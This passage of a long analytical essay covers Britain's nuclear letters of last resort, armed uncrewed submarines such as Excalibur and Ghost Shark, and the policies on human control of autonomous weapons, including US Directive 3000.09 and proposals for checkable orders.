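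If the test was real, it can no longer work as people usually describe it. Crews could hear Radio 4 far from Britain because the BBC broadcast it on long wave, which carries much further than FM or digital radio. Long wave does not penetrate far into the sea (the skin depth at Radio 4's frequency of 198 kilohertz is about 56 centimetres), so the crew would have needed an antenna at or near the surface. The BBC's *Radio 4 broadcasts on Long Wave end on 27 June 2026* (2026) announced the end of the long-wave service because the equipment was ageing and few people still listened. T3's *After 92 years, the BBC shuts down its most groundbreaking radio service* (2026) confirms that the broadcasts stopped that day, about three weeks before Burnham took office.

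*Today* is still on the air, but FM and digital signals from Britain do not reach the middle of the Atlantic. Naval Gazing suggests that crews might now use satellite internet. An ordinary internet connection requires the user to transmit, which an SSBN crew avoids, so a receive-only satellite service would suit them better. The Navy has not said what it does. Losing the signal from one civilian station should matter little if captains do have a series of checks.

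A related story is probably wrong, or at least exaggerated. Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse* repeats a report that submarines went on nuclear alert in 2004 when a power cut took Radio 4 off the air for 15 minutes. A 15-minute outage does not fit a test that lasts several days, and the naval broadcasts would presumably have continued. It is also unclear how anyone ashore would have found out about the alert, since crews on patrol do not transmit.

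### Four options and one anonymous planner

Accounts of the letters usually list four options: retaliate, hold fire, join an ally, or use your own judgement. The evidence for this list is much weaker than the evidence that the letters exist. James Acton, writing on Arms Control Wonk in 2007, quoted an early version of the list that Hennessy had heard from an unnamed "veteran nuclear planner". In it, the captain could be told to join the United States, to go to Australia, to destroy Moscow or the capital of whichever country had attacked, or to use his own judgement.

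The earlier list has no instruction to hold fire, though a captain sailing to Australia would presumably not fire on the way. Later lists, including those from Naval Gazing and Forces News, count joining either ally as one option and add "don't retaliate", which keeps the total at four. These differences suggest that the lists summarise what insiders said rather than copy an official form. When 20 Working Days asked the Ministry of Defence about the options in July 2026, the ministry found no documents. This does not disprove the list, since the Cabinet Office administers the letters. Prime ministers may not be limited to four options anyway, if they can reject all the drafts and write their own.

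There is even less evidence of what any prime minister chose. Knight, in *Finger on the nuclear button*, wrote in 2008 that only two decision-makers had ever revealed what they would have done. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said that he would have used the weapons if he had felt it necessary, and would never have forgiven himself. But he was talking about giving the order himself, not leaving it in a letter. Denis Healey said that he would not have retaliated, but he was a deputy in the 1960s and never wrote a letter of last resort. Forces News says that Major, Blair and Gordon Brown all told the BBC that they had ruled out attacks on civilian targets, but gives no date. Naval Gazing's search in 2026 found only Callaghan's hint, so the Forces News claim is probably a mistake.

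A prime minister might want to hold fire because retaliation would come too late to save anyone. The threat to retaliate may prevent an attack, but Naval Gazing argues in a discussion with readers that once an attack has happened, deterrence has failed and more killing would not achieve any reasonable goal. Secrecy makes this choice easier. Gower points out that an enemy can never rule out retaliation, whatever the prime minister has written. A prime minister can therefore write "hold fire" without weakening deterrence, as long as nobody finds out.

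### What each option delegates

The captain first has to decide whether the time has come to open the letter. The captain's decisions after that differ greatly depending on which option the letter contains.

| Reported option | What the prime minister has settled | What the captain must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | Britain will fire back | Who attacked, and perhaps when to fire and at what |
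| Hold fire | Britain will not fire | Where to take the submarine and its missiles |
| Join an ally | Somebody else will choose | Whether the ally still has a government, and whether a message from it is genuine |
| Use your own judgement | The captain will choose | Whether to fire, at whom and when |

An instruction to "retaliate" or "hold fire" settles the decision before anyone knows the facts. An instruction to retaliate is a form of predelegation, and it may leave the captain more to decide than it seems to. The planner's phrase about the capital of whichever country had attacked would give the captain authority over targets, which SSBN captains do not normally have. During the Cold War the attacker would almost certainly have been the Soviet Union. A captain today might be less sure, and a crew submerged in the Atlantic could not tell who had launched the missiles.

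The "join an ally" option passes the decision to a foreign government. It could give an American president, who normally has no say over a British launch, control of British missiles. It would also require the captain to make contact, and probably to transmit.

Of the four options, only "use your own judgement" delegates the whole decision to the captain. But Acton had heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if ordered to retaliate. Commander Richard Lindsey, who commanded *Vanguard* in 2008, told Hennessy and Knight that he would carry out the letter "without question". Lindsey was speaking on the record about his own job, whereas Acton's contacts were speaking privately about other people, so neither account reliably shows what a captain would do.

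The Navy tries to choose captains who would fire if ordered. Toby Elliott, a former Polaris captain, told Hennessy and Knight that several colleagues had turned down command of a Polaris submarine because they doubted they could fire. Some lost their seagoing posts, which effectively ended their careers. This practice removes officers who admit their doubts, but it gives other doubters a strong reason to keep quiet, as Forsyth and his fellow officer apparently did.

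### Silence caused by a fault

Suppose Britain is at peace and a technical failure stops every British naval broadcast. The captain on patrol knows only that the messages have stopped.

The crew would first want to know whether their own equipment was at fault. They could try another antenna or frequency and listen for foreign stations. If they heard nothing, their receivers would be the most likely cause. Gower writes that an SSBN would break radio silence only if it could no longer be relied on for its deterrent role. A submarine that could not receive orders would seem to meet that condition, so its captain could probably call for help or go home.

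If foreign stations came through clearly, the fault would have to be in Britain. Under the rule in the 1980s brief, the captain would open the first envelope after four hours, even with no sign of an attack. The commander's conditions would then apply, and they would presumably require more than silence. Foreign news would help the captain a great deal, because every surviving station would report the destruction of Britain, while a failure of naval transmitters might not make the news at all. In peacetime, the captain should therefore be able to recognise a transmitter fault fairly quickly.

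The case is harder if the failure happens during a crisis, when the captain already expects war and foreign stations may be jammed or off the air. A small attack could also look like a large one. Naval Gazing argued that after a limited attack the captain would hear radio traffic from the surviving parts of Britain, and would have to contact the authorities there instead of opening the letter. Readers answered that a few explosions could cut power across the country, or damage radio transmitters with an electromagnetic pulse, while leaving most of the population alive. One of them also asked how the captain could tell whether a stranger on the radio was the new prime minister. The captain has codes for checking messages from the old government, but a surviving mayor would not have the codes needed to send one.

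If the captain wrongly concluded that Britain had been destroyed and opened the letter, the result would depend on its instructions. "Retaliate" could lead to a catastrophic nuclear strike by mistake. "Hold fire" would do little harm, because the captain could still obey a genuine order when the broadcasts resumed. "Join an ally" would reveal the mistake, because the first American officer to answer would explain that London had not been destroyed. "Use your own judgement" would let a cautious captain keep waiting.

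An SSBN captain loses little by waiting, because an enemy who cannot find the submarine cannot destroy its missiles. The 1980s brief said similarly that the commander of the fleet did not need standing authority to order retaliation, since Polaris submarines were invulnerable. The head of the Royal Air Force's strike command had that authority if nuclear weapons had exploded in Britain and he could not reach any political authority. He needed it because his bombers had to take off to survive and would soon run out of fuel.

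### Do the letters deserve their fame?

Thin Pinstriped Line argues that the letters matter less than people think, because so much would have to go wrong before anyone opened one. In the 1980s, the prime minister's two deputies were to spend a crisis apart, one in Whitehall and the other at Northwood. The government also planned to disperse "PEBBLE groups" of ministers and officials, each of which could become a new central government and take control of the submarines. An attack would have to eliminate all of them. The most plausible way to do that was a surprise attack in peacetime, before the groups had formed, which British intelligence had considered unlikely since the 1960s. On this view, the letters exist mainly to convince an enemy that it cannot escape retaliation.

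This is persuasive about how likely anyone is to use the letters, but they are still the clearest official case of authority that outlives the government that gave it. Normally a captain who carries out old orders can assume that the people who gave them are still alive and could change the orders or answer for them later. Even Dönitz could try to stop his U-boats in 1945. Whoever wrote a letter of last resort is probably dead by the time anyone reads it, and cannot be asked what it means.

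The government has set some limits on this authority. According to the 1980s brief for the incoming prime minister, Thatcher's instructions "cease to be operative", so a prime minister's letter is meant to lapse if voters remove its author, but to take effect if an enemy kills them. The letters are a precedent for lethal instructions that nobody can revise, but they are not evidence that such instructions work well, because no captain has had to follow one.

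### A letter and a program

A letter of last resort resembles a computer program in that its writer prepares it for a situation they can only imagine and will not be there when the instructions take effect. The four-hour rule could almost be a line of code: if there are signs of attack, or if all broadcasts have been silent for four hours, open the envelope.

Unlike a program, a letter of last resort has a reader who can doubt that it applies. A program written in 2008 might have treated the loss of Radio 4 on long wave as a sign that Britain had been destroyed. From 27 June 2026, that condition would have been met every day because the BBC had retired some old equipment. The program would have needed an update, or other conditions to outweigh this one. A captain who had heard about the closure would have ignored the test. Even a captain who hadn't might have wondered whether there was a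 more ordinary explanation, since radio stations sometimes close.

*Poslední slova*, an article on the Czech technology site Techsvet, similarly contrasts the British captain with the Soviet Perimetr system, which it describes as automatic. But Perimetr keeps a person in the decision, so it seems neither country was willing to leave retaliation entirely to a machine.

The contrast is less sharp with modern software. A programmer can make a system check for other explanations, compare many sources and wait when they disagree. Some AI systems can also point out that a written instruction doesn't fit the circumstances. But the designers have to decide how much doubt to build into the system and how it should respond to that doubt, whereas a captain can doubt an instruction for reasons its author never thought of.

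A captain's doubt can also be a problem for the person giving the instruction. A prime minister who writes "retaliate" wants the captain to obey, and one who writes "hold fire" does not want an angry captain to decide the letter was a mistake. The Navy chooses captains who say they will follow the letter without question, so in this respect it wants them to behave rather like a program.

A program has the advantage over the letter that other people can inspect it. Engineers can run it through thousands of simulated failures and correct its instructions before anyone relies on it. Only the prime minister knows what the letter contains, so the captain who has to carry it out will be the first to discover any ambiguity.

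## What authority do armed uncrewed submarines have now?

No navy is publicly known to have let a UUV choose a target and attack it without a person's decision. But several navies are buying or planning vehicles that could carry torpedoes or mines, and their governments' policies restrict autonomous attacks less than some official statements suggest.

### The firing in Scotland

On 13 September 2026 the Royal Navy launched an American Mk 48 heavyweight torpedo from XV *Excalibur*, an experimental uncrewed underwater vehicle, at a test range on the north-west coast of Scotland. MSubs, a company in Plymouth, built the vehicle, which is 12 metres long and displaces 19 tonnes. Barton reports in *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy* that the Navy received it in December 2025. The launch was part of AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, Britain and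 the United States.

*British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026) reports that the torpedo was an exercise model. The British government called the trial a "live firing" only in the sense that the vehicle launched an actual torpedo. *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible* (Barrett, 2026) describes the trial as still just a proof of concept, and quotes the US Navy's statement that it validated the "mechanical, electrical, and software integration" of the weapon and the vehicle.

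Proving this was useful because a Mk 48 weighs about 1.7 tonnes, nearly a tenth of what *Excalibur* displaces, and the vehicle has to stay stable when it suddenly loses that weight. The torpedo also has to receive power and instructions from a vehicle it wasn't designed for. But compatibility with the torpedo does not show that *Excalibur* can find an enemy submarine or tell it from a neutral one, which is the hard part of a captain's job.

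Public accounts are vague about who gave the command to fire. Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026) describes the test in some detail but doesn't name anyone who gave the command. According to Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements*, engineers gave *Excalibur* a specialist management system "to fire and control" the torpedo. A person could have triggered that system over a radio or cable link, or the software could have triggered it at a point the engineers had chosen beforehand. A person probably gave the command, or at least could have stopped the launch, since test ranges normally control weapons tightly for safety.

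During a 2025 exercise, operators in Australia controlled *Excalibur* while it was submerged on the other side of the world, according to the Royal Navy (2025). An enemy that jammed signals or hunted for the vehicle's antenna would make this much harder.

The next phase of the work, Project CUTLASS, will use a different vehicle, the US company Anduril's Dive-XL. According to Naval Today, the project will cover "command and control architectures" and tactical scenarios, among other subjects. The partners therefore fired the torpedo before they had finished working out how an armed vehicle would receive its orders in a war.

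The trial was a first for Britain and the United States, but Ukraine had already attacked a Russian submarine in the Black Sea with a UUV called Sub Sea Baby (Rafidiarimanda, 2026, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*).

### The vehicles that navies are buying

*Excalibur* is an experimental vehicle, and Britain would take the planned Type 93 to war instead. In late November 2026, according to Shephard's *Could the Royal Navy's Type 93 programme follow the Ghost Shark playbook?*, Britain was still developing the Type 93's requirements. Australia is further ahead, spending A$1.7 billion on Ghost Shark, which Anduril has taken from prototype to production. Australia wants it for surveillance and strike.

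Ghost Shark is an Australian version of the Dive-XL. Dave Allen, who leads Anduril's maritime work in Britain, told Shephard that the Australian navy had chosen the payloads for its own needs, and that the company could adapt the vehicle for other customers. Australia, Britain and the United States could therefore end up with closely related vehicles under three different policies on who may decide to fire. The three countries also agreed in May 2026 to develop payloads that would work on one another's UUVs, so vehicles under different policies may be able to carry the same weapons.

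The US Navy's largest uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) is Boeing's Orca, which is about 26 metres long with its payload section. The Navy ordered it mainly to lay mines. Boeing delivered the first test vehicle in December 2023, years behind schedule. China drove large UUVs through Beijing in a military parade in September 2025, and official commentary mentioned mine-laying. Outside analysts mostly have to guess at their range, weapons and how far they can operate without instructions.

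| Vehicle | Weapon role | Status | Stated rule on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 93 (Britain) | Not settled, but strike is possible | Requirements still in development, November 2026 | National policy requires human involvement suited to the context |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | Surveillance and strike | In production | National policy relies on checks from design through to use |
| Orca (United States) | Laying mines | First test vehicle delivered in December 2023 | Directive 3000.09, which does not cover mines |
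| Large UUVs (China) | Mine-laying, perhaps torpedoes | On public display, September 2025 | National position opposes only a narrow class of autonomous weapons |
| Poseidon (Russia) | Nuclear attack, mainly on coastal targets | Test announced in October 2025 | The president decides on nuclear use |

The rules in the last column are general, and none was written for a UUV that has lost contact, the situation where a rule would matter most.

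Unlike the others in the table, Poseidon is itself a weapon. It is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and Russia designed it to cross an ocean. President Vladimir Putin announced in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run. A crewed submarine has to carry Poseidon to sea and release it, so until launch it seems to be under positive control, like a missile on an SSBN.

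Russia has not explained whether it could stop a Poseidon after launch. Western estimates of the weapon's speed vary widely, but at 100 kilometres an hour it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres. That is far longer than a ballistic missile's flight, and a war could end before the weapon arrived. To stop it, Russia would have to get a message to the vehicle deep under water and be sure that an enemy could not send a false one.

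### A mine that released its own torpedo

Long before anyone armed a UUV, the US Navy delegated attacks to an underwater device, the CAPTOR ("encapsulated torpedo") mine, which it used from 1979. An aircraft, ship or submarine laid the mine in deep water, where it anchored itself and listened for submarines. It was designed to ignore surface ships. When it detected a submarine within range, it released a Mk 46 torpedo, which searched for the submarine with its own sonar and steered towards it. No person decided at that moment whether to fire, and there might have been nobody within hundreds of miles.

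People had made the important decisions earlier, when they chose where to lay the mine and when to arm it. If they laid CAPTORs across a route that only Soviet submarines were likely to use, and kept their own submarines away, almost any submarine the mine detected would be a legitimate target. The mine only had to classify a sound, because the officers who laid it had already determined, or at least guessed, the nationality of its likely targets and the state of the war.

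A mine that cannot receive messages keeps following its last instructions even if the situation has changed, as did the U-boat captains who missed the ceasefire order in May 1945. Some mines switch themselves off after a set time, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

CAPTOR is a good precedent for a navy letting a device release a torpedo without further human approval. It provides little evidence of how well such devices perform, because no CAPTOR is known to have attacked an enemy submarine in war. It is also a weaker precedent for a vehicle that travels. CAPTOR stayed where its owners put it, so they could warn friendly crews away from a small patch of sea. Warning them away from everywhere a UUV might go in a month would be much harder.

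The US Navy has been developing a newer mine of the same type, called Hammerhead, with the idea that the Orca UUV would lay it. Orca would only deliver the mine, which would then attack by itself.

### What the American directive allows

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It sorts weapons mainly by what a person decides rather than by how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. If operators can watch such a system and halt its attacks, the directive calls it operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous system may engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

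The Congressional Research Service points out that the directive does not ban any of these, contrary to a number of news reports. It adds that people expect autonomous weapons to be useful where communications are poor or absent. Submarines routinely operate in those conditions.

Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The US government says "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of a single weapon. Human judgment does not require a person to control the weapon by hand, so a commander could exercise it before a UUV left port, by deciding where it would go, what it might attack and for how long. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement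 (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

Testing must show that a weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will end the attack or get more input from an operator before continuing. A UUV out of contact cannot easily get that input, so it would usually have to end the attack. If the way the system operates changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again.

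Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews if the military need is urgent, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

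The most relevant rule for a submarine concerns lost contact. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform may attack only targets that an authorised operator has already selected if communications are degraded or lost. The directive also lists communications degradation among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

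Two of the orders to submarine captains described earlier illustrate the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. In 1982, the British government selected one ship, the *General Belgrano*, and Commander Wreford-Brown chose how to attack it. A UUV with equivalent orders could still be semi-autonomous if it fired while out of contact. In 1941, Admiral Stark authorized captains to attack Japanese shipping in general. A UUV that selected ships itself under an order like Stark's would be an autonomous weapon system and would normally need the senior review.

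The directive is unclear about cases between these. Its examples of a specific target group include a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, but it does not specify how narrowly an operator has to define the group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hard case, in which drones are sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the drones arrive. The drones might then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and it is doubtful whether the operator's original choice still covers those tanks.

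The difficulty is worse at sea because UUVs are slow and may go a long time without communicating. A flotilla moving at 20 knots can be 200 nautical miles away after ten hours. When the vehicle finds warships, it has to determine whether they are the ones the operator meant. A captain has to do the same and can get it wrong, as Commander Loughlin did with the *Awa Maru*.

The directive also excludes mines. A weapon like CAPTOR, which releases a torpedo without human approval, therefore needs no review under it, while a UUV that did the same from its own torpedo tube probably would. One practical reason to treat them differently is that a mine stays in place. But a UUV that settled on the seabed and waited for a submarine to pass would behave very much like a mine, and a navy that wanted to field it quickly might be tempted to classify it as one to avoid the review.

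### A revision with no published result

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that required the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon had 90 days, so the deadline was 3 September, ten days before *Excalibur* fired its torpedo.

It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The latest version of the directive known to have been published dates from January 2023. Congress may know whether it has changed since, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change and to explain why it was made.

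The last revision changed less than people expected. Breaking Defense reported that it expanded the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limits. The new revision comes in a different political climate. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the department would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the new one because he expected the armed forces to insist on weapons that work reliably.

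The directive's 2023 text does not require a human operator to always be in the loop, since it defines weapons that work without further human intervention and sets out how officials can approve them. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which may be a fair description of what the US military does. A Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. NOTUS notes that the bill, like the directive, does not spell out what that judgment would look like.

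### British policy and the talks at the United Nations

British policy sounds stricter. The Ministry of Defence has repeatedly said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its 2022 policy statement on military AI, ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

According to the same statement, this involvement need not happen at the moment of attack. A person might supervise the weapon in real time, or might control it by setting the limits within which it operates. Under the second arrangement, the Royal Navy could in principle send out a Type 93 with instructions to attack submarines of a certain kind, in a certain area, for a certain number of days, and argue that people had been involved to a degree that suited the context. Ministers have neither said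 that they would accept this nor clearly excluded it. A navy would be most likely to ask for this arrangement under water, because real-time supervision is so difficult there.

Australia has taken a similar approach. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks, it described control over weapons as a system of checks that runs from design and legal review through training to the orders for a particular operation. On this view, no single check has to provide all of the human control.

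Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Countries began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014 and moved the work to a formal group of governmental experts in 2017. The United Nations had set a goal of a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. According to Just Security in mid-2026, the talks had made modest progress but had not met their main goals, partly because governments still disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. A conference to review the whole convention was due in November 2026. The conference works by consensus, so any participating country could block an agreement.

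About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States does not support one, and argues that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. China has expressed support for a prohibition, but in a 2022 paper it defined a weapon as unacceptable only if it has all of several features, including that nobody can stop it after it starts. A UUV that its operators could call off would not meet that definition, at least while they could reach it.

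### Which kind of authority does a UUV hold?

UUVs have some authority over method, since their software has to keep depth, follow a route and avoid obstacles between messages. Navies routinely accept this for unarmed vehicles, and an armed one would need it just to reach its patrol area.

*Excalibur* can physically launch a heavyweight torpedo, but it isn't publicly known whether its software could start the launch without a command from a person, or whether the engineers built in something to prevent that. Such a safeguard matters as much as coded locks did on American SSBNs, because without one a software fault could set off a launch that the rules forbid.

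No UUV is publicly known to have the kind of authority over targets that captains had in the Second World War. CAPTOR came closest, but it could choose only among the submarines that passed it. UUVs are even further from having authority to depart from orders. Engineers can program a vehicle to abandon an attack under certain conditions, and the American directive more or less requires this, but the vehicle is then following an order somebody wrote in advance, which is narrower than the authority the US Navy's 2018 guidance gave captains.

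Outsiders may not find out quickly if this changes. Just Security observes that some weapons can already operate with full autonomy, and that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. Anduril's Altius drones, for instance, can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. A navy could likewise give a UUV more authority by changing its orders or updating its software, without changing the vehicle's appearance.

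## Why did navies trust captains, and can software earn trust the same way?

A navy that wanted to let a UUV choose its own targets could say that it already gives captains this authority. Spelled out, the argument from precedent has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Navies accept lethal decisions that captains make out of contact.
2. They accept these decisions because captains are competent and have to obey orders.
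3. Engineers can make software that is competent and has to obey orders.
4. Navies may therefore give software the same authority.

Navies have accepted such decisions mainly when they involve conventional weapons. SSBN captains normally have to wait for someone else's order to launch nuclear missiles, so the argument could at most justify letting software fire torpedoes and similar weapons.

### Who argues this way?

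No officer or scholar appears to have published the whole argument. McGeehan, a US Navy officer, comes closest in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 1*. The essay starts from mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them work out how. McGeehan suggests that a commander could turn the mission and the rules of engagement into parameters, upload them to a vehicle and send it off to solve problems along the way. In the second part, on the maritime security website CIMSEC, McGeehan calls relying on mission command for machines "a return to the Navy's cultural roots".

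McGeehan quotes Rear Admiral Caspar Goodrich, who served in Asia before and after the telegraph arrived. Goodrich said that before it "one was really somebody out there", but that afterwards an officer was just an errand boy at the end of a wire. In January 1941 Admiral King, who later had Commander Loughlin court-martialled over the *Awa Maru*, complained that American admirals were telling subordinates how to do things as well as what to do.

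McGeehan mentions the question of whether machines should have authority to use lethal force, but sets it aside to discuss how naval leaders need to change their thinking. McGeehan also concedes that an autonomous system may not judge a new or ambiguous situation as a human would, and gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms followed their criteria without understanding the context and briefly wiped $1 trillion off the stock market. McGeehan's argument supports giving machines authority over method, but does not establish that they should have authority over targets.

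The title of a post for the U.S. Naval Institute made a similar appeal to tradition, promising a "return to trust at sea" through autonomy. According to a summary in NOSI's *US Navy* (2014), the post predicted that new technology and new threats would move naval vehicles away from remote operation.

Goodrich's complaint is also a reason to doubt that navies trusted captains because the captains were competent. Navies had little choice before the telegraph and radio, and they often gave orders from a distance once they could. In 1941, a navy that refused to trust its captains would have had to keep its submarines in port, but a navy that doubts its software today can still use a UUV to watch and report, and leave the shooting to crewed submarines.

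But necessity can't be the whole explanation, because navies have always been selective about which officers they trust.

### How navies choose their captains

An officer usually serves for more than ten years before commanding a submarine. In Britain, the officer must also pass the Submarine Command Course, known as Perisher, which the Royal Navy began in 1917. A former captain, called "Teacher", runs the course. Students spend several months in classrooms and simulators, and Teacher sends home anyone who isn't good enough to go to sea.

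The rest take turns commanding a real submarine. The Royal Navy's *Would-be submarine commanders put to the test aboard HMS Artful* (2021) describes a four-week sea phase in which warships, helicopters, a patrol aircraft and a second submarine played the enemy. In one exercise, students had only the boat's visual system and a stopwatch to keep clear of warships, some of which charged straight at them. A warship at 30 knots covers about 1,000 yards a minute, so a student who looks away for too long may not have time to go deep. The exercises run day and night, and students have to manage their sleep well enough to keep making good decisions.

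Five students went to sea on that course and three passed, but those figures leave out any who had already failed ashore. The usual failure rate is uncertain. Forces News' *'Perisher'* repeats a rumour that it has been over 50%, while The National Interest's *The Royal Navy's Perisher Submarine Training is The Best In the World* implies that it is typically just under half. Either way, a large share of experienced, carefully selected officers fail, so the Royal Navy evidently does not treat a good service record as proof that somebody can command.

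Teacher's decision is final. Students who fail cannot try again and rarely serve in submarines afterwards. According to Forces News, students can make mistakes and still pass if they notice and correct them before endangering the boat. Students mainly fail because they lose track of the situation, focus too narrowly or rely too much on one tool. Those who pass normally serve as second-in-command before commanding a submarine. Australia now runs a similar course, and two officers passed the first one, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Inaugural Australian submarine command course* (2022).

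For nuclear duty, navies also need to know whether people are dependable. The US armed forces screen those who work with nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program. Officials review their medical and service records, and supervisors and colleagues then watch for signs such as drug use, heavy drinking or emotional strain. A commander can suspend someone over a doubt without proving wrongdoing. Such screening works poorly against people who hide what they think. Robert Forsyth and his fellow officer hid their views in this way if they really agreed not to fire Polaris without evidence of an attack on Britain.

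Shared doctrine makes captains more predictable. Captains and the admirals above them have mostly served in the same boats, taken the same courses and read the same guidance. An admiral who has commanded a submarine can reasonably guess what a captain will do with an order that doesn't quite fit the situation.

Finally, navies can remove a captain. The US Navy removed cautious captains in the Second World War, and in 2021 it removed the captain of USS *Connecticut* and two other leaders aboard after the submarine hit an underwater mountain. The Royal Navy can also use "administrative action" to correct professional shortcomings without accusing anybody of an offence. Removal can't prevent the first mistake, but it stops that captain from making another and gives other captains a reason to be careful.

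### Orders that a computer can check

The Naval Research Advisory Committee (2012) consulted more than 80 experts on autonomy for the US Navy and concluded that building trust was one of two essentials. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have tried to build that trust with "ethical control", a way of writing orders for uncrewed vehicles so that people can read them and computers can check them. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) describe the method in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems*, a study for the missile maker Raytheon, where Wu worked.

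A planner divides the mission into phases, such as launch, search and return, and gives each phase a goal. A phase can end in success, failure or an "exception", which includes an actual or threatened breach of an ethical constraint. The planner decides which phase follows each outcome and adds constraints such as safe zones or periods when the vehicle may not fire. Software then converts the orders into an ontology, a formal description of the things in the mission and how they relate, and checks it for contradictions and missing steps. The last stage is a simulation.

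Limiting each phase to three outcomes makes the orders much easier to check. If a mission has eight phases and the vehicle never repeats one, there are at most 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of outcomes, and a computer can check them all. A mission that repeats a step (a search, for example) also needs a stopping rule, such as a time limit or minimum battery charge. In 2020, Brutzman and colleagues listed automating this exhaustive testing as future work.

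The school's researchers originally wanted software that reasoned more like a captain. In the 1990s they built an underwater vehicle called *Phoenix*, whose top layer of software stood in for a submarine's commander. It worked well at sea, but they realised that they could not, in general, prove that a mission based on human-style reasoning was correct. For its successor, *Aries*, they used simpler logic, which was less like a captain's reasoning but let them check every possible outcome.

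In one of their example missions, an enemy arranges for a warship's radio and radar signals to come from a hospital ship, hoping that armed uncrewed vehicles guarding a nearby fleet will attack the ship. In one version, the vehicles react to the signals alone and attack, which is a war crime. In the other, they must compare the signals with other evidence and classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown. A person must then confirm the classification and authorise lethal force. Nobody does, so the vehicles hold fire, report the threat and search for whoever is responsible.

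The better orders prevent the vehicles from relying on a single kind of evidence, which can also cause a Perisher student to fail. But these orders also depend on a person, and a UUV out of contact can't ask one. Brutzman and colleagues allow people to give some authorisations in advance, but the vehicle would then have to recognise the trick by itself. If its orders were to attack anything with that warship's signals, it would sink the hospital ship. An enemy could try a similar trick under water with a decoy that plays the sound of a submarine.

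Checking the orders can show that the vehicle will not attack a ship it has classified as neutral, but not that it will classify the ship correctly. The researchers think machine learning could help with classification if used carefully, but consider it unsuitable for following rules of engagement. They also insist on human supervision of any uncrewed system that could use lethal force. They compare the relationship between a commander and a vehicle to mission command, but do not conclude that software should have a captain's authority.

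The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* proposes that vehicles qualify for missions much as sailors do, with a "qualification card" for each type of mission. At the lowest of four levels, a vehicle may help rescue a sailor while its commander is close by. At the highest, it may use lethal force where an enemy is trying to deceive it, but still only with human authorisation. Testers would try to provoke the vehicle into breaking its constraints and record the results for every version of its hardware and software. The stated aim is to make commanders confident enough to authorise lethal force from such vehicles.

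Their other proposals deal with lost and forged messages. A digital signature would let a vehicle confirm who sent an order, and a shared record of messages would reveal gaps. A check for gaps might have alerted Loughlin to the messages he had missed about the *Awa Maru*.

### A directive signed in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt focuses on the person who sends the vehicle out. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide.

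The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, using simulations. A simulator could compress weeks of slow patrol into the few moments that mattered, or slow down a cyberattack that was too fast for a person to follow. The finished document would include:

- the vehicle's capabilities and weaknesses, and the conditions it can operate in
- the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply
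- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for each function
- safety procedures, and what to do with a damaged vehicle
- the records it must keep for later review

As with medical consent, a commander's signature is not meaningful authorisation if the information they received about the vehicle was misleading or incomplete. Devitt argues only that a justified autonomous weapon should have a directive of this kind, not that any particular one is justified.

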